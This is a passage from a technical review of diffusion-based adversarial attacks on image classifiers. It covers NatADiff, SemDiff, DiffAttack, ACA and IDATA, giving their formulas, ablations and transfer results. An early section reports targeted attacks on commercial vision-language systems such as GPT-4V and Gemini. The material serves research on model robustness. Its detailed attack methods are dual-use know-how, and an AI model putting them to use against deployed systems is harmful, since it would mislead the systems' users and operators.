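| Img2LLM | 14.8% | 40.6% | 43.8% |

AdvDiffuser's low scores show that a diffusion prior alone does not produce transfer. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores to AdvDiffuser's fixed mask, which protects too much of the image, and to the denoising steps, which remove much of the high-frequency pattern.

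The number of surrogates seems to matter more than the diffusion model. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with one surrogate encoder instead of four and measured how similar the victim model's description was to the target sentence. For BLIP2, the similarity was 0.493 without an attack, 0.528 with one encoder and 0.644 with all four, so one encoder produced about a quarter of the gain. For Img2LLM, it produced less than a tenth. With one encoder, the norm-bounded SIA attack also did slightly better than AdvDiffVLM on BLIP2 and LLaVA.

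Against commercial systems, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 37% of images for GPT-4V (SIA-CWA got 35%), 17% for Gemini (12%), 26% for Copilot (25%) and 58% for ERNIE Bot (50%). Each system was tested on only 100 images, so the attacks differed by two images on GPT-4V and one on Copilot, which is weak evidence about which attack is better.

Those systems are now about two years out of date, and the little evidence on later ones does not favor the attack. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) describes AdvDiffVLM's success against commercial models as limited, and claims in its title a success rate of over 90% for a different attack on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In their 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise conclude that diffusion-based attacks still fall short against closed frontier models.

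## Steering generation between the true class and the target class

NatADiff adds a second kind of guidance to AdvDiff's surrogate gradient, one that needs no classifier. It prompts the diffusion model for an image of both classes at once, such as "toilet paper and tiger" when the true class is tiger and the target is toilet paper. The target features then come from the diffusion model, so classifiers other than the surrogate should also recognize them. Collins and colleagues took the idea from natural adversarial examples, which often contain something associated with the wrong class.

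### A prompt with two classes

NatADiff uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which takes text prompts. At each denoising step the model predicts the noise three times: with an empty prompt, with the name of the true class $y$, and with a prompt that gives the target class $y_a$ and then the true class. Subtracting the empty-prompt prediction leaves two directions:

$$v_y=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing),\qquad v_{\text{both}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\text{“}y_a\text{ and }y\text{”})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing).$$

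Here $x_t$ is a noisy latent code. The attack adds both directions to the empty-prompt prediction and subtracts the surrogate's gradient $g$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+(1-\lambda)\,w\,v_y+\lambda\,w'\,v_{\text{both}}-s\,\sigma_t\,g.$$

The four weights do the following:

- $w$ sets how closely the picture follows the true-class prompt, as in ordinary classifier-free guidance.
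- $w'$ does the same for the two-class prompt.
- $\lambda$, which the paper calls $\mu$, divides the guidance between the two prompts. At $\lambda=0$ the two-class prompt has no effect, which leaves AdvDiff's combination of a true-class prompt and a surrogate gradient.
- $s$ sets the strength of the surrogate's gradient.

In the main experiments, $w$ and $w'$ are both 7.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the true-class direction has a strength of 6 and the two-class direction has a strength of 1.5. When $w$ and $w'$ are equal, the prompt terms reduce to ordinary classifier-free guidance with a blended prediction, which weights the true-class prediction by $1-\lambda$ and the two-class prediction by $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore changes the direction of the guidance but not its nominal strength.

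In the earlier example, the model predicted noise of −0.4 without a label and −0.5 with the true class. We can treat the value in that example as one entry of a latent code. If the two-class prompt gives −0.3, then with $w=w'=3$ and no surrogate gradient, the guided prediction is −0.7 at $\lambda=0$, −0.58 at $\lambda=0.2$ and −0.4 at $\lambda=0.5$. The corresponding estimates of the clean value are 0.65, 0.56 and 0.425. At $\lambda=0.5$ the guidance cancels because the two prompts shift the predicted noise for this entry by equal amounts in opposite directions.

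Predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of a log probability, so blending two predictions in a weighted average corresponds to the product $p(x_t\mid y)^{1-\lambda}\,p(x_t\mid y_a\text{ and }y)^{\lambda}$. This product is large only if neither factor is very small, so the blend favours pictures that are plausible under both prompts. As with any guided sampling, this reasoning motivates the method but does not guarantee anything about the samples.

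### One denoising step

A step of NatADiff goes as follows:

1. Predict the noise with the three prompts and blend the predictions.
2. Use the blended prediction to estimate the clean latent code, and decode it into a picture $\hat x_0$.
3. Apply several image transforms $A_1,\dots,A_K$ to $\hat x_0$, run the surrogate on each result and average its logits, the raw class scores that it turns into probabilities.
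4. Compute the gradient of the target's log probability with respect to the latent code, divide it by its length, and subtract $s\sigma_t$ times the result from the predicted noise.
5. Take an ordinary DDIM step with the new prediction.
6. In a certain range of noise levels, add noise back and repeat from step 1, for five passes in all.

With $\ell$ for the surrogate's logits, steps 3 and 4 compute

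$$\bar\ell=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(A_k(\hat x_0)\big),\qquad g=\frac{\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y_a\mid\bar\ell)}{\big\|\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y_a\mid\bar\ell)\big\|_2}.$$

The text and the algorithm differ slightly on step 2. The formula in the text estimates the clean image from the true-class prediction alone, but the algorithm uses the blended prediction.

The transforms help because cropping, rotating or shifting an image often disables small adversarial patterns. Suppose a pattern raises the target's logit by 6 in one of four transformed copies and has no effect in the others, while a visible roll of toilet paper raises it by 3 in all four. The average increase is 1.5 for the pattern and 3 for the roll, so the gradient now points more towards the roll. This technique is not specific to diffusion models, since the norm-bounded attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also compute gradients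 on altered copies of the image.

In AdvDiff, the push fades as the surrogate becomes confident. Dividing the gradient by its length prevents this, but also makes the push quite large. At $s=50$ and $\sigma_t=0.6$, the predicted noise changes by a vector of length 30. The prediction has 16,384 entries, one for each number in the latent code, so spreading the change evenly would shift each entry by about 0.23, compared with a typical entry size of about 1.

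Step 6 is called time-travel sampling. To return from an earlier time $s'$ to time $t$, which has more noise, the sampler draws

$$x_t=a\,x_{s'}+b\,z,\qquad a=\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{s'}},\qquad b^2=\sigma_t^2-a^2\sigma_{s'}^2,$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. With the values from the DDIM example ($\alpha_t=0.8$ and $\alpha_{s'}=0.9$), $a$ is about 0.89 and $b$ about 0.46. An entry of 0.25 would go back to 0.22 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. The fresh noise is larger than the entry itself, so the next pass can undo a bad change. The diffusion model thus gets several chances to turn the surrogate's push into something realistic before the sampler moves on.

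The diffusion timesteps run from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). Time travel runs between 800 and 500, and the surrogate's gradient starts at 700. Before that, only the prompts shape the image. About 60 of the sampler's 200 steps fall in the time-travel range, and repeating them brings the total to about 440 denoising steps per image.

If the surrogate doesn't assign the finished image to the target, NatADiff tries again with a larger $s$, up to five attempts in total. Its success rates on the surrogate therefore include successes from these retries.

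### Random targets and similar targets

Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images in each run, using ResNet-50, Inception-v3 or ViT-H as the surrogate. ViT-H is a very large vision transformer and the strongest classifier in the study. They tested each set of images on these three models and six others: ResNet-152, the transformers Max-ViT, Swin-B and DeiT, and a ResNet and an Inception network, both adversarially trained.

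They chose the targets in two ways. One was to draw a random class for each image. The other, similarity targeting, takes the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true class. It encodes all class names as vectors with CLIP's text encoder $E$ and picks

$$y_a=\underset{c\neq y}{\arg\max}\;\frac{E(y)\cdot E(c)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(c)\|}.$$

The pseudocode has "argmin" in place of "argmax", which would select the least similar class, so anyone implementing the method should follow the formula.

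| Surrogate | Targets | Errors on the surrogate | Mean errors on the other eight | FID against ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| ResNet-50 | similar | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |
| Inception-v3 | random | 97.9% | 49.8% | 66.6 |
| Inception-v3 | similar | 99.4% | 63.4% | 50.5 |
| ViT-H | random | 98.5% | 70.0% | 88.0 |
| ViT-H | similar | 99.6% | 66.0% | 53.9 |

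The paper's error figures are all misclassification rates, and it does not report the targeted success rate. The 51.8% for ResNet-50 with random targets is therefore only an upper limit on targeted success. Across the eight victim classifiers, the misclassification rate ranges from 36.8% on ViT-H to 60.1% on Inception-v3.

The nine models misclassified 5.7% of clean photographs on average. The results table, like AdvDiff's, has no row for unattacked images from the diffusion model.

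With the two convolutional surrogates, similar targets raised the mean by 12 to 14 points, which makes sense because less has to change in the picture. Similar targets also make the attack less useful. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they can lead to less serious errors, such as confusing one dog breed with another. An attacker who needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign can't let a text encoder choose the target. People may also struggle to tell whether the picture still shows the original breed.

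Collins and colleagues also measured FID against ImageNet-A, a collection of natural adversarial examples, and the scores raise a question about the motivation for NatADiff. For ResNet-50, images with random targets scored 77.3, those with similar targets 95.9, and clean photographs 94.7. By this measure, the images with similar targets, which caused more errors, were no closer to natural adversarial examples than ordinary photographs were.

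A smaller test used Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, with five generated images per breed. When NatADiff generated images using ResNet-50 and random targets, ResNet-152 misclassified 30.8% of them and a vision transformer misclassified 27.6%. Similar targets raised these rates to 37.3% and 35.7%. Transfer was weaker than on ImageNet, but better than for plain classifier guidance with random targets, which reached 17.3% and 19.5%.

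### Which parts matter

Collins and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with random targets, changing one part at a time. Removing the image transforms lowered the average error rate from 56.8% to 48.7% over all nine models, and from 51.8% to 42.4% over the eight models other than the surrogate. The surrogate's own error rate rose slightly, from 96.9% to 98.7%. This fits the claim that the transforms suppress features that only the surrogate responds to. The transforms also made the images somewhat less realistic, with an FID of 66.5 compared with 56.7 without them.

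The weight on the two-class prompt had a larger effect over its full range:

| Two-class weight $\lambda$ | Mean errors, all nine models | Mean errors, without the surrogate | FID against ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 46.7% | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 53.4% | 48.2% | 63.6 |
| 0.2 | 56.8% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| 0.3 | 60.1% | 55.4% | 63.8 |
| 0.4 | 65.1% | 60.9% | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 61.7 |

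At the weight used in the main experiments, however, the two-class prompt adds only about five points on the unseen models. NatADiff's full gain is about 20 points over Collins and colleagues' version of plain classifier guidance, which averaged 31.4% on the same eight models. Roughly three quarters of that gain remains at $\lambda=0$ and comes from the rest of the method, including the transforms, the time travel and the earlier start of the surrogate's gradient (700 instead of 200). Collins and colleagues show what time travel does to an example image but don't measure its separate effect on transfer.

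The paper also says that without the two-class prompt, its improved surrogate gradient failed to steer images towards natural adversarial examples. The FID against ImageNet-A gives this claim little support, since it improves only from 78.9 at $\lambda=0$ to 77.3 at $\lambda=0.2$ and worsens at higher weights.

Higher weights are unsafe because some images then contain both objects and others contain only the target, which is a label flip. If a picture shows a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper, "toilet paper" is not clearly a wrong answer. Yet both kinds of image raise the misclassification rate, and they can also improve the FID, because a clean picture of toilet paper is realistic. On these two measures alone, $\lambda=0.5$ would look like the best setting. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after looking through the images by hand, and they note that the best value seems to differ between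 pairs of classes.

The wording of the prompt matters less. Collins and colleagues tried eight versions, including "next to" and "behind" in place of "and", with 150 images for each. The average error rate across the nine models ranged from 54.7% to 62.4%. Much of this spread could be chance, because the error rate on a single victim model has a standard error of about four points at this sample size. "A photo of", followed by the target and then the true class, did best, but they kept the plain version because its images scored higher for quality.

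For 12 pairs of classes, NatADiff also plots its generated images together with real photographs of both classes, using ResNet-50's features (the numbers the network computes just before its class scores) reduced to two dimensions. The generated images form clusters between the two classes. This is consistent with steering towards a boundary, but ResNet-50 was also the surrogate for these images. An attack that changes the surrogate's prediction has to move the image's features towards the target class, so the plots would be more convincing with features from a network that the attack had not used.

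### What people saw

To check for label flips at $\lambda=0.2$, Collins and colleagues showed each of 22 people 60 randomly selected images from the ResNet-50 runs with both random and similar targets. Because untrained people don't know many ImageNet classes, the study used only 148 classes that are easy to recognise. For each image, participants said whether it contained the true class, the target class or neither.

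They saw the true class in 91% of cases, the target in 7% and neither in 2%. Collins and colleagues combine the last two figures into a label-flip rate of 9%, although only the 7% are strictly flips. This suggests that flips explain only a small part of the transfer from ResNet-50. Even if every image in the 9% fooled every victim, those images would account for at most nine of the 52 points for random targets, assuming that the easy classes are representative.

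That assumption could be wrong, since flips are harder to detect in classes that few people can name. The study also pools random and similar targets, so it can't show whether one kind flips more often. The three answers participants chose from did not include "both", so someone who saw a tiger and a toilet roll could have answered "tiger". The 91% may include pictures that contain both objects.

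### Artefacts with ViT-H

ViT-H is the only surrogate for which random targets caused more errors on other models than similar targets did, 70.0% compared with 66.0%. Collins and colleagues say that visible artefacts in the images inflate the 70.0% rate, which is NatADiff's highest for random targets by a wide margin. The image-quality measures support this. The FID is 88.0, the worst of any run in the main results, and the inception score, for which higher is better, is 15.3 compared with 26.0 for ResNet-50.

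They attribute this to ViT-H's more accurate boundaries between unrelated classes. ResNet-50 might classify a tiger with a few papery features as toilet paper. ViT-H requires stronger changes, which makes it hard for the diffusion model to produce a realistic picture that satisfies both the prompt and the classifier. The attack then keeps altering the picture until it no longer looks realistic. The settings make this worse, because the gradient strength starts at 100 for ViT-H, twice the value for ResNet-50, and rises by 50 after each failed attempt. In a separate test of gradient strength, image quality also dropped at high values for ViT-H.

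The misclassification rate counts every wrong label, so a badly distorted image can raise it even if no classifier assigns the image to the target class. The human study used only images made with ResNet-50, so there is no evidence on whether people still see the true class in the ViT-H images.

Collins and colleagues say that these artefacts occur only with ViT-H and random targets. But random targets also clearly reduced image quality for the other two surrogates, so milder distortion may contribute to their error rates too. The ViT-H result may also indicate a limit to this approach. If a strong classifier labels an image toilet paper only when it contains a lot of toilet paper, there may be few images that fool it and still look like a tiger to a person.

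### Steering by attributes

An attacker can steer the content of a picture without naming the target in the prompt. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) proposes two methods that work on the latent code. One fine-tunes the code or the diffusion model, and the other uses a mask to combine the code with another image's. *SCA* (2024) also changes the latent code, and argues against perturbing the vectors that represent the prompt because they carry much of the meaning the attacker wants to keep. NatADiff partly avoids this problem because it leaves the true-class prompt intact and adds a second prompt with a small weight.

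*SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers generation with attributes such as "smiling" or "young". The noise-predicting network in most diffusion models is a UNet, which compresses its input into a small grid of features and then expands it again. SemDiff adds a change to this grid and leaves the prompt and latent code as they are. Each number in the grid describes more of the picture's content than a single pixel or latent entry does.

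For each attribute, a small network learns what change to add. Its training loss compares two directions in CLIP's shared space for images and text:

$$1-\cos\big(E_I(\hat x_0^{\text{edit}})-E_I(\hat x_0),\;E_T(\text{“smiling face”})-E_T(\text{“face”})\big),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The loss is lowest when the edit moves the picture in the same direction as the added word moves the text. Two more terms keep the edited picture close to the original and raise the surrogate's probability for the target class. The attribute is therefore adversarial from the start. Training takes one pass over 1,000 images for each attribute, whereas NatADiff needs no training.

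SemDiff also changes the DDIM step, using the edited noise prediction for the clean estimate and the original one for the noise that it puts back:

$$x_{s'}=\alpha_{s'}\,\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\tilde\epsilon}{\alpha_t}+\sigma_{s'}\,\epsilon,$$

with $\tilde\epsilon$ for the edited prediction and $\epsilon$ for the original. In the ordinary step an edit enters both terms, and its two effects largely cancel. With the numbers from the DDIM example, a change of −0.1 in the predicted noise moves the next value by about 0.068 under SemDiff's rule, but by only 0.024 under the ordinary one.

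To attack, SemDiff adjusts a weight $u_{i,t}$ for each attribute $i$ during the early denoising steps. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ as fixed coefficients, it minimises

$$-\log p_f(y_a\mid\hat x_0^{\text{edit}})\;-\;c_1\log p_{\text{aux}}(y\mid\hat x_0^{\text{edit}})\;+\;c_2\sum_i|u_{i,t}|.$$

The first term pushes the surrogate's prediction towards the target class. The second is meant to keep a separate classifier, VGG-16, predicting the true class, much as Song and colleagues did with their GAN. The third keeps the edits small. Later steps run without edits, and the last ones add fresh noise to improve image quality.

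This objective partly works against transfer. It rewards images that fool the surrogate but not VGG-16, so an image that satisfies it perfectly does not transfer to VGG-16. Dai, Liu and colleagues hope that the two networks make fairly unrelated errors, which would make VGG-16 a reasonable stand-in for a person. But if the same feature would cause both networks to misclassify an image, the loss discourages that feature, even though it is the kind that transfers. NatADiff doesn't have this conflict because it uses the prompt to preserve the true class.

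SemDiff's main results are white-box, with success rates between 94.6% and 100% on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer across tasks with faces, animals and ImageNet classes. In seven of eight comparisons, its images had a lower FID than those of AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser and the GAN attack. The face task was to get a picture of a woman classified as a man. Because there are only two classes, any misclassification hits the target, so the 100% success rate on this task is weak evidence of how well SemDiff can target one class among 1,000.

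The main text has no transfer test between ordinary classifiers. Its closest test uses an adversarially trained network, which misclassified 64.9% of the ImageNet images made with ResNet-50, compared with 58.7% of AdvDiff's images.

The ablations on faces show how much of the success comes from the attributes themselves. The table gives results on ResNet-50 with the surrogate's loss included in the attribute training and without it:

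| Attributes | Success with the surrogate's loss | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Five attributes together | 100% | 76.6% |
| Smiling only | 100% | 90.6% |
| Bushy eyebrows only | 99.9% | 69.3% |
| Strong jawline only | 99.2% | 45.6% |

A plain "strong jawline" edit fools the classifier less than half the time, even though the attack can keep strengthening it. Training the edit against the classifier raises the success rate to almost 100%, with less than half the average weight. The trained edit must therefore contain something besides a stronger jawline, and part of that could be a pattern specific to ResNet-50. Testing whether both kinds of edit transfer to other classifiers would help to settle this.

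ScoreAdv left open whether the surrogate should receive the noisy image or the estimate of the clean one. In another ablation, SemDiff succeeded on 100% of faces with the clean estimate and on 65.7% with the noisy image. This supports NatADiff's use of the clean estimate, although the result comes from a white-box test on a two-class task.

SemDiff's attributes can add features of the target class, much as NatADiff's two-class prompt does. To make a classifier mistake dogs for cats, Dai, Liu and colleagues used "happy" and three cat features as attributes: fur, a short snout and pointed ears. A dog with all three cat features may no longer look like a dog, and they checked the images with VGG-16 and quality scores instead of human labels. For ImageNet pictures of any class, they used sunshine, fog and three kinds of blur. These are unlikely to change an image's true class, but they add no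 features of the target class, so there is little reason to expect a different classifier to choose that class.

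## Optimising the latent code of an existing photograph

AdvDiff and NatADiff generate images from random noise and rely on a label or prompt to fix the true class. An attacker who starts from a photograph already has an image that people label correctly, and only has to change it while keeping its subject recognisable.

### The common procedure

A typical attack on a photograph's latent code goes as follows:

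1. Encode the photograph $x$ as a latent code $z_0$.
2. Run DDIM inversion for $\tau$ steps to get a partly noised code $z_\tau$.
3. Add a change $\delta$, which is zero at first.
4. Denoise $z_\tau+\delta$ and decode the result into a picture $x'$.
5. Give $x'$ to the surrogate and compute a loss.
6. Backpropagate the loss through the surrogate, the decoder and the denoising steps, use the gradient to update $\delta$, and return to step 4.

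Each round runs all the remaining denoising steps, so the surrogate always receives a fully denoised image, whereas in AdvDiff's guided steps it receives a noisy one.

Write $R_\tau$ for the $\tau$ denoising steps and $D$ for the decoder, so that $x'=D(R_\tau(z_\tau+\delta))$. With $d$ for some measure of how much the picture has changed and $c$ for its weight, the attacker minimises

$$\begin{aligned}\text{untargeted: }&\log p_f(y\mid x')+c\,d(x',x)\\ \text{targeted: }&-\log p_f(y_a\mid x')+c\,d(x',x),\end{aligned}$$

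where $y$ is the true class and $y_a$ the target. Only one term differs, but the literature has concentrated on the untargeted version. ACA, IDATA and HAM, three of the attacks discussed below, all use a loss that pushes the picture away from its true class. The paper on DiffAttack does the same in its main experiments and reports a targeted test in an appendix.

### DiffAttack and its attention losses

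*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffAttack, which uses Stable Diffusion with a 20-step sampler. It inverts the photograph by only 5 steps, a quarter of the way to pure noise. The photographs measure 224 × 224 pixels, so the latent code has 3,136 numbers. The attack adjusts this code 30 times, with the name of the true class as the prompt.

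The attack's two extra losses use the attention layers of the noise-predicting network. In these layers, each position in the picture collects information from elsewhere, and a map records how much it takes from each source. Cross-attention collects from the words of the prompt, so the map for "goldfish" is strongest where the fish is. Self-attention collects from other positions in the picture, and its map follows the layout. The full loss is

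$$10\log p_f(y\mid x')+10{,}000\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar C)+100\,\|S-S_0\|_2^2.$$

$\bar C$ is the cross-attention map for the class name, averaged over the denoising steps. $S$ and $S_0$ are the self-attention maps with and without the change $\delta$.

The variance term spreads the attention evenly. If four positions have attention of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.0675, and if all four have 0.25, it is zero. When the attention is even, the diffusion model no longer links the word "goldfish" to any particular part of the picture. Chen, Chen and colleagues reason that a network that can locate a goldfish is in effect a second surrogate, so a picture that confuses it should also confuse other classifiers.

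With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the variance term raised the average misclassification rate on ten other networks only from 33.5% to 34.6%. Adding an actual second surrogate helps much more. When Chen, Chen and colleagues dropped the variance term and attacked VGG-19 and ResNet-50 together, the rate on the remaining nine networks was 72.9%, compared with 59.9% for the original attack on VGG-19 alone.

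The self-attention term preserves the layout of the photograph. Texture, colour and fine detail can still change, including in the background, and the background changes help the attack transfer. In one experiment, the attack used the cross-attention map as a mask and changed only the main object. The pictures stayed closer to ordinary photographs, but the misclassification rate on other networks fell from 34.6% to between 23.5% and 26.7%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing the structure controls raised the rate from 61.8% to 74.5% but made the pictures less like ordinary photographs, increasing the FID from 63.9 to 96.2.

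Unseen networks misclassified an average of about 61% of the images DiffAttack made using ResNet-50, 35% of those made using Inception-v3 and 78% of those made using ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The same networks misclassified 10.6% of the clean photographs.

### DiffAttack with a chosen target

For the targeted test, Chen, Chen and colleagues removed the variance term, which weakens the true class without favouring another. They used VGG-19 as the surrogate and took the targets from their dataset, a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with assigned target classes.

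| DiffAttack from VGG-19 | Target reached on VGG-19 | Mean on ten other networks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | 61.4% | 0.1% | 74.7 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 99.8% | 3.7% | 147.2 |

The text defines the success rate in this table as 100% minus accuracy, which can't be right. Even the clean photographs would then have a success rate of about 10%, so 0.1% only makes sense as the percentage of images classified as the target.

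The same surrogate gave a misclassification rate of 61.8% in the untargeted test, so transfer almost disappears once the attacker chooses a target class. Part of the reason is that the default attack often fails on VGG-19 itself, because the diffusion prior and the small updates keep the picture too close to the original to reach an arbitrary target. With larger updates the attack nearly always succeeds on VGG-19, but the pictures are badly distorted, and the best result on any other network is 6.3%. Chen, Chen and colleagues consider this improvement less meaningful because of the loss in fidelity, and they did not ask people what the distorted pictures showed.

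One of their less successful experiments is also relevant to targeting. They kept the latent code fixed and changed the vectors that represent the prompt, starting from the name of the surrogate's second most likely class and pushing the surrogate towards that class. Inception-v3 misclassified 86.6% of the pictures, about as many as with the standard attack. The other networks misclassified only 19.9%, compared with 34.6% for the standard attack.

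In the other, they rewarded the attack for moving the picture towards the surrogate's runner-up classes, both in the surrogate's output and in the cross-attention maps. With four runners-up, the misclassification rate rose from 86.1% to 94.1% on the surrogate but fell from 34.6% to 30.9% on other classifiers. Even this mild form of targeting, towards classes the surrogate already ranked highly, reduced transfer. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that requiring particular classes leaves fewer possible solutions for the attack.

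### ACA starts from the noise

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which is designed to change a photograph's shape, texture and colour together. Earlier unrestricted attacks usually changed only one of these. ACA uses Stable Diffusion with 50 denoising steps and inverts the photograph through all 50.

Before the attack, ACA has to find a code that reproduces the photograph. Plain DDIM inversion works reasonably well at a guidance strength of 1, but Stable Diffusion normally runs at 7.5, and the stronger guidance magnifies the small errors of inversion. ACA corrects this in three stages:

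1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, writes a prompt for the photograph.
2. DDIM inversion at strength 1 produces a series of increasingly noisy codes $z^*_0,\dots,z^*_{50}$, and ACA saves all of them.
3. ACA denoises again at strength 7.5. At each step it adjusts the vectors for the empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$, so that the step lands on the saved code.

The third stage minimises

$$\big\|z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\,\text{caption},\,\varnothing_t)\big\|_2^2,$$

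where $\bar z_t$ is the code reached so far. DiffAttack borrows the same technique. Chen, Li and colleagues also tested pictures that had gone through this process without any attack, a control that the transfer tables for AdvDiff and NatADiff lack. Ten networks misclassified 7.4% of these reconstructions and 6.8% of the original photographs, so reconstruction explains almost none of ACA's success.

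The attack itself leaves the caption and the empty-prompt vectors alone and changes the noise. It raises the surrogate's loss for the true class, minus 0.1 times the mean squared difference from the original. For ten rounds it computes

$$g_k=g_{k-1}+\frac{\nabla}{\|\nabla\|_1},\qquad \delta_k=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_{k-1}+0.04\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the noise and the clip keeps every entry of $\delta$ between −0.1 and 0.1. An entry that moves in the same direction three times in a row reaches the limit. So this "unrestricted" attack does have a fixed limit, but on the starting noise instead of the pixels. Entries of the noise have a typical size of about 1.

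The difficulty is computing $\nabla$. Backpropagation needs the values that the network computed inside every denoising step, and storing them for 50 steps takes more memory than a GPU has. ACA therefore replaces the derivative of the whole denoising process with a constant. Since $z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, holding the noise $\epsilon$ fixed gives

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t}=\frac{1}{\alpha_t},$$

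which is about 14.6 at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion. The actual number has no effect, because the update normalises the gradient and then keeps only its sign. The more questionable assumption is that each entry of the noise affects only the same entry of the finished code. In a real denoising network each entry influences many others, and the predicted noise changes with $z_t$ instead of staying fixed. AdvDiff uses a similar shortcut when it corrects its starting noise.

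A final function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. For values above 1, the published formula returns almost 0, which would turn overexposed pixels black, so an implementation presumably needs to add 1 to the result.

### What ACA changes

The table below gives the average misclassification rates on networks other than the surrogate. Natural Color Fool, an earlier attack that recolours parts of a photograph, was among the strongest alternatives in the study.

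| Surrogate | Natural Color Fool | ACA |
|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 40.9% | 56.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.3% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B | 35.4% | 58.7% |

With ViT-B as the surrogate, every other network misclassified between 54.9% and 64.6% of the pictures, an unusually narrow range. Chen, Li and colleagues take such results to mean that the natural-image manifold determines transfer independently of the model's architecture. A less favourable explanation is that some pictures no longer clearly show their original class, which would make them hard for any classifier.

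The ACA paper acknowledges that a picture's main subject sometimes changes, perhaps because the caption describes it poorly. The paper's image-quality measures can't show how often this happens, because they score each picture without comparing it to the original. ACA's pictures scored higher than the clean photographs on every measure. Nobody asked people to label the pictures.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, measured LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network computes for two pictures and is 0 if they are identical. ACA's pictures were about 0.38 from the originals, and DiffAttack's about 0.14. A small change to the starting noise can thus alter a picture considerably, since it affects every denoising step that follows. They also found that ACA's average rate on other networks was 60.5% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate but 36.7% with Inception-v3, so the choice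 of surrogate matters more than the original tests suggest.

### Why depth is expensive

DiffAttack and ACA are at opposite ends of a trade-off over how deeply to invert the photograph. The early denoising steps set the composition, so a deeper inversion lets the attacker control more of the content but also increases the risk of destroying it. Before Chen, Chen and colleagues added the self-attention loss and the better reconstruction, FID was 66.7 when they inverted 5 of 20 steps and 97.9 when they inverted 10. With both additions, it was 62.3 at 5 steps, close to the 57.8 of the clean photographs.

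Memory use also grows with depth, roughly in proportion to the number of steps according to Pan and colleagues. DiffAttack needs about 14 GB of memory and 30 seconds per picture at a depth of only 5 steps.

Long chains also make the gradient unstable, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 20 steps, a gradient that grew by 20% at each step would end up about 38 times larger, while one that shrank by 20% at each step would fall to about 1% of its original size. In practice the factors vary between directions and images, so a few directions can dominate the update.

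The attacks deal with these problems in different ways:

| Attack | Where it changes the code | How it gets the gradient | What holds the picture in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | after 5 of 20 steps of inversion | backpropagation through all 5 steps | self-attention maps |
| ACA | after 50 of 50 steps | replaces the denoising derivative with a constant | caption, limit on the noise, pixel distance |
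| IDATA | after 20 of 50 steps | recomputes the steps while backpropagating | unchanged fine detail, LPIPS |
| HAM | at every step from an intermediate point | backpropagation from each step to the finished picture | mean and spread of the clean codes |

### IDATA makes the steps reversible

Pan and colleagues avoid storing the denoising process by making it exactly reversible, an idea they adapt from an image-editing method called EDICT. An ordinary DDIM step has the form $z_{t-1}=a\,z_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$. To undo it, one would need the noise prediction at $z_t$, which is the unknown. IDATA runs two copies of the latent code, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and updates each one with a noise prediction made from the other:

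$$u^x=a\,z^x_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y_t),\qquad u^y=a\,z^y_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x).$$

Given only $u^x$ and $u^y$, one can run the network on $u^x$ and solve the second equation for $z^y_t$, then run the network on $z^y_t$ and solve the first equation for $z^x_t$.

The pixel in the earlier DDIM example started at 0.1 with a noise prediction of −0.4, and its step had $a=1.125$ and $b\approx-0.239$. If both copies start at 0.1, $u^x$ is about 0.208. If the network predicts −0.38 at that value, $u^y$ is about 0.203. Going backwards, the network again predicts −0.38 from 0.208, and $(0.203-0.239\times0.38)/1.125$ recovers 0.1 for the second copy, up to rounding. The network's prediction at 0.1, which is −0.4, then recovers the first copy in the same way.

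After each step, IDATA mixes the copies so that they don't drift apart:

$$z^x_{t-1}=p\,u^x+(1-p)\,u^y,\qquad z^y_{t-1}=p\,u^y+(1-p)\,z^x_{t-1}.$$

This process is also reversible, so backpropagation can start from the final codes and rebuild each earlier state as needed. Memory use no longer grows with depth, but every step requires two noise predictions instead of one, and the network has to run again during the backward pass.

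In the ablation, this reduced peak memory to 13.1 GB, from 37.9 GB when everything is stored. Checkpointing is a simpler and common way to save memory. It stores only the codes between steps and reruns the network for a step when that step's gradient is needed. Each code has 3,136 numbers, so storing 20 of them takes well under a megabyte. Almost all the memory goes to values inside the network, so checkpointing should avoid most of the memory use without a second copy of the code.

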